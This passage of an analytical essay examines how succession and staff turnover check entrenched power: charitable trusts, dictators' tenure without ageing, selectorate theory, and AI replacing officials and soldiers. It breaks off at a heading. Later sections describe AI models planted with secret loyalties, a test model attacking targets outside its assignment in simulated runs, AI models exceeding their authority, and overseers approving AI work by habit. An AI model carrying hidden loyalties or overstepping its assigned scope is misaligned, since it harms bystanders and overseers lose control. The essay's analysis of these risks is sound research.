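Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976, after more than 30 years as a trustee. In his resignation letter, he complained that he saw little recognition in the foundation's work that capitalism had created its wealth. No other member of the family joined the board until 2019.

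The foundation had not broken its charter when Ford resigned, although people often cite his resignation as a warning that successors will betray a founder. The charter said nothing about defending capitalism, and Ford himself had approved the broad programme that his staff went on to develop. He was still alive and on the board while most of the change took place, but his position and name were not enough to stop it, because by then the staff and the other trustees had aims of their own.

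### When a purpose becomes impossible

Courts in England and the United States can change a charitable trust's purpose under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". They need this power because charitable trusts are generally exempt from the legal limits on how long a trust can last. Someone must first show that the original purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal. Traditionally, the court then asks whether the donor had a general charitable aim or cared only about the specific project. If the aim was general, the court looks for a new purpose close to the old one. Otherwise, the gift may fail and go to the donor's heirs.

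Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. His relatives contested the will, and by the time a Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, the United States had abolished slavery. The court had to choose a new use for the money without being able to ask him, and directed it towards helping freed people. Jackson would very likely have approved.

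Courts are much less willing to step in when a purpose is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares were worth about $10 million at first, but Shell soon bought the company that issued them, and the trust's value rose to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused, because spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impractical, even if it would have done more good elsewhere.

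Some lawmakers have since relaxed the test. Since 1960, English law has allowed changes when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money, and many US states now let courts change a purpose that has become wasteful. These reforms make a repeat of the waqf problem less likely, but they also give judges more room to decide for themselves what a dead donor would have wanted. Judges are also replaced over time, so the meaning of "as near as possible" may drift.

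### What enters a field when a star dies

Turnover can also let in better ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested Max Planck's suggestion that science moves forward as older scientists die. They compared the small fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading researchers were still alive.

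After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published a little over 8 per cent more on average, and within about five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of these scientists had not been active in the field before. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

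Few of the stars had been able to block rivals by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a field's dominant figure. But fewer outsiders entered after a star died if the star's collaborators held influential positions on funding committees or at journals, or if the field was especially close-knit. A leader's death therefore does less to renew a field when the leader's allies still control who can enter it.

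The study cannot show that science is better off when a leading researcher dies early, because citations measure influence rather than truth, and the field also loses whatever the researcher would have discovered. A scientific field also has little in common with a government, since nobody needs its leading figure's permission to publish a paper. In an autocracy, a dead ruler's allies usually control appointments, money and the police, so people with different ideas may have to wait several successions for a chance.

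## How long rulers would last if they did not age

A dictator who did not age would put off the succession, and any change of aims that came with it, until somebody removed him. Bryan Caplan estimated that if Stalin had stopped ageing, there would be an 80 per cent chance that he was still ruling Russia 65 years after he actually died (reported in Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*).

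Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He had built a statistical model of authoritarian leaders, which suggested that without ageing they would stay in power about four years longer on average. They now last about 12 years, so this would be an increase of about a third.

These estimates are far apart. An 80 per cent chance of lasting 65 years means a chance of losing power of only about 0.3 per cent a year. An average rule of 16 years means a chance of about 6 per cent a year, which would give a ruler less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 65 years. But Caplan was talking about one of the most secure dictators in history and Sandberg the average one, so both could be partly right.

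### Caplan's reasoning

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's view that totalitarian regimes either softened through succession or fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons from 1949, which made an invasion very unlikely. A Stalin who did not age would therefore have escaped both dangers.

Caplan also gives a reason to doubt his own figure. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the main reason totalitarian regimes don't last is that freer countries exist alongside them. Those countries invent more and grow richer, so they can afford stronger armies, and people under totalitarian rule can see what they are missing. He thinks the most serious danger to the regime is that its leading members lose faith in it. Stalin might have killed the doubters, as he had before, but the Soviet Union would have kept falling further behind its rivals.

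Caplan's estimate of 80 per cent seems too high, even for Stalin, partly because it allows a total risk of only 0.3 per cent a year. Men in their thirties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, mostly from accidents, suicide and illness. If Stalin had kept the health of a man that age, these dangers alone could have accounted for about half of the total. The rest would have to cover every coup, assassination, revolt and war for 65 years.

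### How Sandberg's model separates age from other causes

Sandberg used a proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long people survive or keep a job. In this model, a ruler's risk of losing power is a baseline risk, which depends on how long he has ruled, multiplied by a factor for his age.

To estimate the age factor, the model compares each ruler who lost power with others who had ruled for just as long and kept it. If a dictator fell in his tenth year, for example, the model compares him with others in their tenth year. If the rulers who fall tend to be older than those who stay in power, age appears to raise the risk of falling. This method works only because rulers take power at different ages, so one may be 50 in his tenth year and another 70.

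Suppose each extra decade of age multiplied the risk by 1.3. At 80, a ruler who took power at 50 would face about 2.2 times the risk (1.3³) that he would face if he had stayed 50. A researcher can remove this increase by holding every ruler at the age when he took power, then calculate how long the rulers would have lasted.

Modelling how age affects every kind of exit has an advantage over simply ignoring deaths, because age can lead to a ruler's removal while he is still alive. Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria had a stroke in 2013 and seldom appeared in public afterwards. The army pushed him out in 2019, when he was 82, and his poor health was one of the protesters' main complaints. A count of deaths in office would omit his case, but a model of all exits could include it.

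Sandberg said in the interview that the result came from a small model he had been playing around with, and he does not appear to have published the analysis, so other researchers cannot check which leaders he included or how uncertain the four-year figure is.

He explained that a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, because a new dictator has many enemies, and falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors. After a fairly safe period it slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Most dictators lose power before age matters much, so abolishing ageing would add little to the average time in power. But without ageing, a dictator who had survived the early years might stay in the safe period for a very long time.

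### Two kinds of ruler

A small change in rulers' average time in power can hide a large change for a few of them. Suppose an ordinary ruler has an 8 per cent chance of removal each year and a 2 per cent chance of death. If these risks never change, he can expect to rule for 1/(0.08 + 0.02), or 10 years. An entrenched ruler has only a 1 per cent chance of removal each year but, being older, a 4 per cent chance of death. Suppose also, for simplicity, that ageing causes all the deaths.

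| | Ordinary ruler | Entrenched ruler | Average if 5% are entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rule with ageing | 10 years | 20 years | 10.5 years |
| Expected rule without ageing | 12.5 years | 100 years | 17 years |

If rulers did not age, their average time in power would rise by about six years, while an entrenched ruler's expected time in power would grow fivefold. Only one in 20 rulers is entrenched, but this group would account for more than 60 per cent of the increase in the average. The chance that a new ruler lasts a century would rise from about one in 2,600 to one in 53.

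The effect on the world would also be larger than the average suggests, because rulers who stay longer hold power for a larger share of the time. Although only 5 per cent of new rulers would be entrenched, they would govern about 10 per cent of these countries at any given time with ageing, and about 30 per cent without it.

*Against immortality?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern. It points out that many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and argues that if they were immortal, one of them would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it. One such ruler would be enough, so a small increase in how long the average dictator lasted would be little comfort.

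Sandberg worried more about universities than about dictatorships. A professor who never aged might keep getting better at academic politics and keep a post forever. Tenured professors are almost never removed, so nearly all turnover comes from retirement and death.

### How long-serving autocrats leave office

The example depends heavily on how many rulers are entrenched and how safe they are. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz provide some evidence in their 2022 study of 181 autocrats, excluding monarchs, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Those who had ruled for 20 years or more most often left power by dying in office.

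If the risks of leaving office are constant and independent of one another, and death accounts for a share *s* of exits, removing death multiplies a ruler's expected remaining time in office by 1/(1 − *s*). The multipliers below come from applying this formula to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures.

| Autocrats in power for at least 20 years | Died in office | Expected remaining rule without death |
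|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 1.4 times as long |
| Personalist rulers | 40% | 1.7 times as long |
| Personalist rulers aged 65 or over | 50% | Twice as long |

Death would account for 80 per cent of exits among the entrenched rulers in the example, so they are much safer from removal than the typical long-serving autocrat. Such rulers could still exist, because a group in which half the rulers die in office could include some who were almost impossible to remove and others who were lucky to have lasted 20 years. Five of the eight leaders of the Soviet Union died in office, including the two who served longest, Stalin and Brezhnev.

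Sandberg said that most dictators fall victim to the dangerous people around them, which may be true of dictators in general but is much less true of those who last. Coups removed only 10 per cent of the long-serving autocrats, while protests removed 24 per cent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think a long-serving ruler becomes vulnerable to protests because the people around him stop telling him bad news and he loses touch with the public.

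These figures allow a rough check on Caplan's estimate. Stalin was a personalist ruler who died at 74 after well over 20 years in power. Post-Cold War autocrats of this kind ruled for an average of 36 years, 16 years beyond the 20-year mark. If half of them died in office, their risk of removal was about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an unageing ruler would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting another 65 years, which is much higher than Sandberg's average implies but far below Caplan's 80 per cent.

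The true figure for Stalin could well be higher, since he had more control over his country than most recent autocrats have had. Many of the 181 autocrats in the study never reached 20 years in power, so the groups must be fairly small, and a few different outcomes could change the percentages noticeably.

A ruler's continued survival would probably be bad for the people he ruled. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to increase towards the end of a long rule, and that it increased most under rulers who later died in office. Repression tends to ease in the five years after a ruler leaves, especially if he had ruled for at least 20 years. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) writes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died. This relief might not come if the ruler never died.

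### Would rivals still wait?

These calculations all assume that a ruler's enemies would behave as they do now. Today they know he will eventually die, so some of them wait. If he stopped ageing, they would have more reason to strike, as the heir in the earlier example did.

*Alternation through Death*, a study of old age among autocratic rulers, suggests that choosing an elderly leader can partly substitute for a term limit. Venice elected its doge for life, but the average doge was 68 when he took office, compared with 33 for European kings in the same period. A rival family could expect another chance at the office fairly soon, and the city had few coups. Strong councils also limited what a doge could do, so the doges' age was probably only part of the reason.

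If rulers did not age, a city could no longer limit their time in office by age. Rivals might insist on a fixed term instead, or try to remove a ruler before he became secure. The risk of removal could then rise enough to offset some of the years gained by not ageing. But a ruler who survived the first attempts would have unlimited time to build up his defences.

Historical data cannot show which effect would be stronger, because every ruler in it was mortal and everyone around him knew it. Even Fidel Castro and Kim Il-Sung, two of the twentieth century's longest-serving autocrats other than monarchs, held power for less than 50 years, so there is no record of how secure a dictator would be after more than a century in power.

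### Dictators are already getting older

Longer lives may already be keeping autocrats in power. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers three explanations: dictators live longer, have become harder to remove, or are older when they first take power. The first two fit the evidence better.

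Pew Research Center data in The Spectator's *How many countries are led by an octogenarian?* show a similar gap. In 2023, the median age of leaders was 58 in free countries and 69 in countries that were not free. *The Age of World Leaders* (Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk, 2025) puts the average age of all presidents and prime ministers in the 2020s at slightly above 60, between Nyrup's two averages.

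Nyrup's second explanation makes ageing more important as a limit on power. Suppose an ordinary ruler's risk of removal fell from 8 to 4 per cent a year, while his risk of death stayed at 2 per cent. He could then expect to rule for about 17 years, or 25 if he did not age. Abolishing ageing would add more than eight years to his rule, compared with two and a half at the higher risk of removal. If dictators have become harder to remove since 1950, evidence from earlier decades would understate how many years of rule they could now gain by living longer.

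Nyrup argues that older dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Growth may suffer partly because they have little time left. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, finds that growth slows when a dictator expects to rule for less time, whether because he might die or lose power. A ruler who did not age would have more reason to invest in the country's future, provided he felt safe from removal. He might therefore manage the economy better than an old dictator, but his subjects would have to endure his other policies for much longer.

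### What AI has contributed to research on ageing

Some of today's most powerful autocrats are at least curious about living longer. In September 2025, an interpreter's microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality, according to a New York Times Magazine article quoted in NextDraft's *Elixer of Life*. But according to International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?*, no therapy has yet been shown to extend healthy human lifespan.

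The most prominent recent result concerns rentosertib, a drug that the biotech company Insilico Medicine designed with the help of AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026 the company published a new analysis of blood samples from 42 of the 71 patients in an earlier trial. The analysis applied six "ageing clocks", models that use proteins in the blood to estimate how old a person's body is.

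In a 12-week trial, predicted ages fell in patients who took an AI-generated drug and changed little in those on a placebo. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports reductions of about 2.6 to 6.2 years, depending on the aging clock used. The effect was strongest around the fourth week.

This doesn't show that the patients will live longer. Nobody has tested the drug's effect on ageing in healthy people, and since all the patients had the same lung disease, the clocks may have registered only an improvement in that disease. Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard professor who helped build one of the clocks, called the result the first clear evidence that a person's predicted biological age can be reduced. The Week's *AI may have cracked the anti-aging code* reports that he also warned about the small sample and the unreliability of the clocks. The cardiologist Eric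 Topol told the New York Times that the drug looked encouraging but had not yet had a definitive trial, in a report carried by Business Standard as *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*. A larger trial began in July 2026, but it will test whether the drug treats the lung disease, not whether it slows ageing.

In 2025, OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported using an AI model to redesign the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. International Business Times reports that the new versions increased the activity of certain stem cell markers more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins, and that the treated cells had less DNA damage. The experiments used cells in a laboratory, so the redesigned proteins are still a long way from being a treatment.

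Neither result shows that any animal or person lived longer. Researchers have extended the lives of mice by other means, most reliably with rapamycin, a drug doctors already used to prevent transplant rejection. That discovery came from conventional laboratory work, and nobody has shown that rapamycin lengthens human life. Mice live only two or three years and most often die of cancer, so a drug that helps them may do much less for people.

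A treatment that only slowed ageing would still matter to an entrenched ruler. In the earlier example, halving his risk of death from 4 to 2 per cent a year would lengthen his expected rule from 20 to 33 years. The ordinary ruler would gain only about one year. Halving his risk of removal instead would give him nearly seven more years, almost three times what he would gain from never ageing. For most dictators, AI that helped them control their officials and police would prolong their rule more than a cure for ageing would, and it might well arrive sooner.

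## What changes when AI systems replace the staff

AI could help a ruler control his officials and police by watching them more closely, but it could also do their jobs. Replacing them would change succession more, because a new leader takes power only if enough officials and soldiers decide to obey him. If AI systems did their work and obeyed whoever had authorised access, a new leader with that access would not need people to decide to obey him.

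### The arrest of Beria

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without an agreed successor. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government, Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's secretariat, and Lavrenty Beria controlled the police and the security service. Khrushchev wanted to remove Beria, but Beria's men guarded the Kremlin, so nobody could just order his arrest. Khrushchev sounded out the other leaders one by one. He and Malenkov then recruited a small group of army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who waited in a nearby room during a meeting on 26 June and came in to arrest Beria. Army units moved into Moscow in case the security troops fought back, but there was no resistance.

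Each stage of the plan against Beria depended on people who could have chosen differently. Any of the leaders could have warned him, and the officers risked execution if the plan failed. They all had to guess what the others would do. Those who helped could also hope for a reward. Zhukov, whom Stalin had sent to provincial commands, became defence minister in 1955.

Suppose that AI systems had guarded the Kremlin, run the security service and driven the tanks. If Beria had had sole access to them, Khrushchev would have had no officers to recruit. If Malenkov had had it, he could have arrested Beria on the first day, without needing Khrushchev's help or owing Zhukov anything. Neither man would have had to canvass for support, guess who would give it, reward those who did or risk being refused. The outcome would have depended only on who obtained access when Stalin died. If the systems had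 required two people's approval, those two would still have had to bargain, but only with each other.

Such a succession might well be less bloody. A civil war needs two armies, and there would be only one if every unit obeyed the same person. But the winner would be much harder to remove later. Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out in 1964 with the help of the head of the security service. They could hardly have done so if the service had consisted of programs that answered only to Khrushchev.

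### What loyalty costs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains why leaders have to reward their supporters. In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with a possible say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or, in a one-party state, perhaps the party's members. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support a leader needs to stay in power. It may include millions of people in a democracy but only a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

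A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as roads and safe streets, or with private ones, such as contracts and bribes. Private goods are cheaper when a leader has to please only a few hundred people, but pleasing millions costs less with public goods. According to selectorate theory, this is why leaders with large coalitions tend to govern better.

Loyalty also depends on how easily a leader could replace a supporter. Someone who deserts to a rival may help the rival win and then be dropped for people the rival prefers. This is more likely when the coalition is small compared with the selectorate, so the leader can pay his supporters less in total and still keep them.

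Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend and needs the support of *W* of the 1,000 people who could help him govern. Losing one supporter would bring him down. A rival promises to share the whole $100 million among his own *W* supporters in his first year. After that, the rival will pay what the old ruler paid, but he will choose his supporters again from all 1,000, so a deserter has a *W*/1,000 chance of keeping a place. Everyone values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's.

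A loyal supporter receives *z* million dollars every year, which is worth 10*z* million in total. A deserter gets 100/*W* million at once, plus a *W*/1,000 chance of later payments worth 9*z* million. To make loyalty worth at least as much as desertion, the ruler must spend at least 10/(1 − 0.9 × *W*/1,000) million dollars a year on his supporters.

| Supporters needed | Total cost per year | Payment to each | Left for the ruler |
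|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $52.6 million | $58,000 | $47.4 million |
| 500 | $18.2 million | $36,000 | $81.8 million |
| 100 | $11.0 million | $110,000 | $89.0 million |
| 10 | $10.1 million | $1 million | $89.9 million |

Most of the saving comes before the coalition gets very small. Cutting it from 100 supporters to ten saves the ruler less than $1 million, because the rival can then offer each of the ten $10 million. AI that only shrank a dictator's already small coalition would therefore save him little money. Replacing the whole coalition would be different, because a rival would have no supporters to bribe.

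In the same example, automation could also make loyalty more expensive. Suppose AI replaced everyone except ten engineers, and the ruler needed five of them to keep the systems running. He would depend on half of the remaining pool, so their loyalty would cost $18.2 million, much more than he paid when he needed 100 people out of 1,000. He would therefore want engineers who were easy to replace.

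The evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that many of the original statistical results depended on how Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had controlled for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita's group ran new tests and said the theory held up. The theory also explains little about supporters who act from belief or fear, and some of Stalin's supporters acted from both.

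### Taking power with fewer people

People who want to seize power need cooperation too. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But the KGB's own special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. The people who built the systems could also build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and then took part in a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and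 design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

An illegal order is more likely to be carried out when it needs fewer people. Suppose the order fails if anyone refuses it, and each person has a 99 per cent chance of obeying. If it needs 200 officers who decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance is about 95 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

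MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect loyal AI to reduce a dictator's need for human supporters, which would make it easier for him to keep the state's values fixed. But they think automated forces would create new ways to lose power. An insider who wrote or maintained the software could plant hidden instructions in it. A foreign enemy could also hack the systems and take control of the army, rather than just disabling it as a cyber-attack on an ordinary army might.

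A ruler who replaced his staff with AI systems would also have to trust those systems. A ruler can use one set of guards to watch another, but if he had replaced them all with AI, he would have few people left who could check what the systems were doing or stop them.

Replacing staff with AI systems would be dangerous for the ruler too, because officers would see it coming while they still commanded troops, and they would have a reason to act before their replacements were ready. A cautious ruler might automate slowly, starting with clerks and surveillance and leaving armed units until last. The officers would probably notice, but each might hope that somebody else would take the risk of stopping him.

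### Leaders who inherit systems they cannot change

Turnover could also stop limiting power without anyone trying to seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and workers can strike. As AI does more of the work, people lose this influence. Leaders may lose influence too, and could remain only nominally in charge of systems too complex for them to review.

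Governments already depend on some computer systems that few people understand. In April 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's benefits system still used. When Congress raised unemployment payments that spring, many legislators would have preferred to match the payment to each worker's previous wage. Congress settled on a flat increase of $600 a week, partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily do the matching.

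AI could limit a new leader's choices much more, because it would also do the analysis behind them. Imagine a finance minister who takes office promising to cut taxes on small firms. The AI system that prepares the budget forecasts that the cut would cause a large deficit. The officials who once made such forecasts have retired, and other ministries' systems depend on the same figures. The minister could overrule the forecast, but she could not tell whether it was wrong. If she backs down, the old tax policy continues despite the change of minister.

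Ordinary staff turnover would make this worse. If 8 per cent of the people who know how to do a job by hand left each year and nobody trained replacements, about 43 per cent would remain after ten years and 19 per cent after 20. A leader who wanted to switch the system off would first have to rebuild the workforce, which might take longer than a term in office. Meanwhile, rival states or companies that had kept theirs would pull ahead.

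Human oversight may not help much if the overseers stop paying attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests to check an AI system's work may start approving them by habit. They might then serve mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. The paper suggests deliberately making approval somewhat harder, so that overseers have to think first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces may shrink too gradually for anyone to notice before it is gone. It concedes that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems, which makes it hard to measure.

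An institution's aims could also shift without any turnover, while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. Those teams will win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects different values. A newspaper, for example, might keep all its editors but gradually come to publish what its AI assistants tend to suggest.

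### Whether people would let it happen

People can depend on AI without having lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that many reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and change policy, but it counts this as disempowerment only if people permanently lose the practical ability to do so. By this test, the finance minister still has power if a determined government could replace the system within, say, ten years, and she loses it only if no later government could replace it either.

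*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Most airline passengers cannot fly a plane, but they still choose where to go. They can do this because they would notice if they landed in the wrong city. A voter can notice whether the hospitals are open, but would find it much harder to tell whether a budget forecast was honest. So the argument is most convincing where people can judge the results for themselves.

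Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. Their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that might slow it, and it treats the public largely as onlookers. Jedlička thinks people would organise well before they lost their influence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so a loss of control in one country would not automatically spread to the rest.

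These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the studios still needed the screenwriters, whereas later strikers might not be needed. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would not disrupt their former employer's work. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions still depend on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces that would face any later revolt.

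*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the most pessimistic account of the timing. In its simulations, institutions permanently lose the ability to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge the decisions extends this to only 25 to 35 years, because the challenges require skills that the institutions are losing. These figures come from a model rather than from real institutions, so they are weak evidence about how long the process would take. The paper's proposed remedy is more useful. It would require people to make some important decisions themselves, even if AI could make them faster, so that institutions don't lose the skill of deciding through lack of practice.

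### How much work AI does now

Some of the clearest figures on delegation come from the companies that build AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the measure doesn't cover decisions about money, staff or strategy. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in them could affect the result.

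Even so, the growth over six months is striking, and it fits with other figures. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had recently used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected even faster progress, predicting in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months.

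OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

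These companies matter partly because they use their most advanced systems before anyone else does. Stix and colleagues warn that outsiders know very little about this internal use, and that a company could build up a lot of power before a government noticed. The companies' own figures are therefore useful but hard to check.

Governments have given AI less of their work, but a military example shows how little control humans can have. In *"Lavender"* (2024), the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system of that name to flag as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army disputed this, saying that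 the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, people still formally made the final decision, but the AI made most of the choices that mattered. Replacing those officers would have changed little, because their successors would have received the same list and the same 20 seconds. The commanders, however, still controlled how the system was used and could have required a longer check at any time.

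In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, saying it would make tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and a new prime minister could take away its title.

### AI staff that exceed their orders

A ruler could rely on AI staff only if they did what he told them and nothing else. Current systems do not always do this. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October. In the company's internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authority.

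The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar problem in an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), researchers tested the model before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable OpenAI model, did this in only 6.3 per cent of runs, so greater capability came with less obedience, at least in this test.

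A ruler can bribe or threaten a disloyal general, who wants something for himself, but an AI system may exceed its orders simply by pursuing its task in ways that nobody intended. If a security system disabled a neighbouring country's power grid to protect the ruler, it could start a war he did not want. He would need people to watch for such mistakes, and they would become part of the coalition he had hoped to do without.

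This limit on AI staff may not last. Developers are working hard to make their models more obedient, and success would also make them more useful to a dictator. OpenAI could hold back a model that was not ready, but a ruler in the middle of a succession struggle might use one anyway, since the alternative could be prison or death.

### AI staff that refuse

Developers can also train AI to refuse some orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. According to the document, people trying to seize power illegitimately have usually needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by making those people unnecessary, so it wants Claude to see itself as one or more of these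 "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

The constitution also suggests how to tell whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, such as winning an election, or relies on fraud or force. It should also consider whether the person is acting openly and remains accountable to courts, voters or a free press.

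These questions would often be hard to answer during a succession. After Islam Karimov died, Uzbekistan's elite bypassed the constitution and handed over power peacefully. AI officials that insisted on the written rule might have turned that handover into a struggle. If they had accepted whatever the elite agreed on, they would have offered little protection against a coup the elite supported.

AI systems would also be less likely than people to decide independently whether to refuse an order. In the earlier example, an illegal order that needed 200 officers had a 13 per cent chance of success when each officer was 99 per cent likely to obey, independently of the others. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If the model has a 99 per cent chance of obeying and every copy does the same, the order has a 99 per cent chance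 of success. But if developers could make the model refuse reliably, an entire army would refuse at once, which human soldiers have seldom done. Much would then depend on how one company had trained the model.

It is uncertain how well such training would hold up under pressure. Anthropic's constitution describes the company's aims, and the company acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect. A ruler could split an illegal order into tasks that seem harmless, with one copy of the model compiling a list of addresses and another planning a convoy's route. Human officials can also miss the purpose of such tasks, but they talk to one another and hear the news, so they may discover it.

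The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some of those it trains for specialised uses, and a government that disliked Claude's limits could use another company's AI or build its own. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand that it lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A ruler whose AI refuses an order might need only a different supplier, whereas one who dismisses a general for refusing still has to find another general willing to obey.

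Even a model that always refused a ruler's worst orders would provide only part of the check that human staff do. Human officers sometimes remove a leader, as Zimbabwe's did with Robert Mugabe in 2017. The constitution asks Claude to decline or raise concerns rather than take drastic action of its own, and not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Few people would want AI systems to decide for themselves when to overthrow a government, but an army of systems that refused the worst orders and carried out the rest could leave an entrenched ruler in place indefinitely.

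## AI that carries out a leader's wishes after death

Even a ruler with perfectly obedient AI staff will die, and the staff will then obey whoever inherits access to them. The dead ruler's wishes may count for little. In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a letter advising the Soviet Communist Party to remove Stalin as general secretary. After Lenin died in January 1924, the party's leaders let congress delegates hear the letter in private, chose not to publish it and kept Stalin in his post. An AI system trained to think like Lenin could have argued with them, and if it had also controlled the police, it could have removed Stalin itself.

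In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a founder's aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The aims could be a dictator's, but they could also be to ban certain weapons or to require that people always make big decisions democratically.

### How the plan would work

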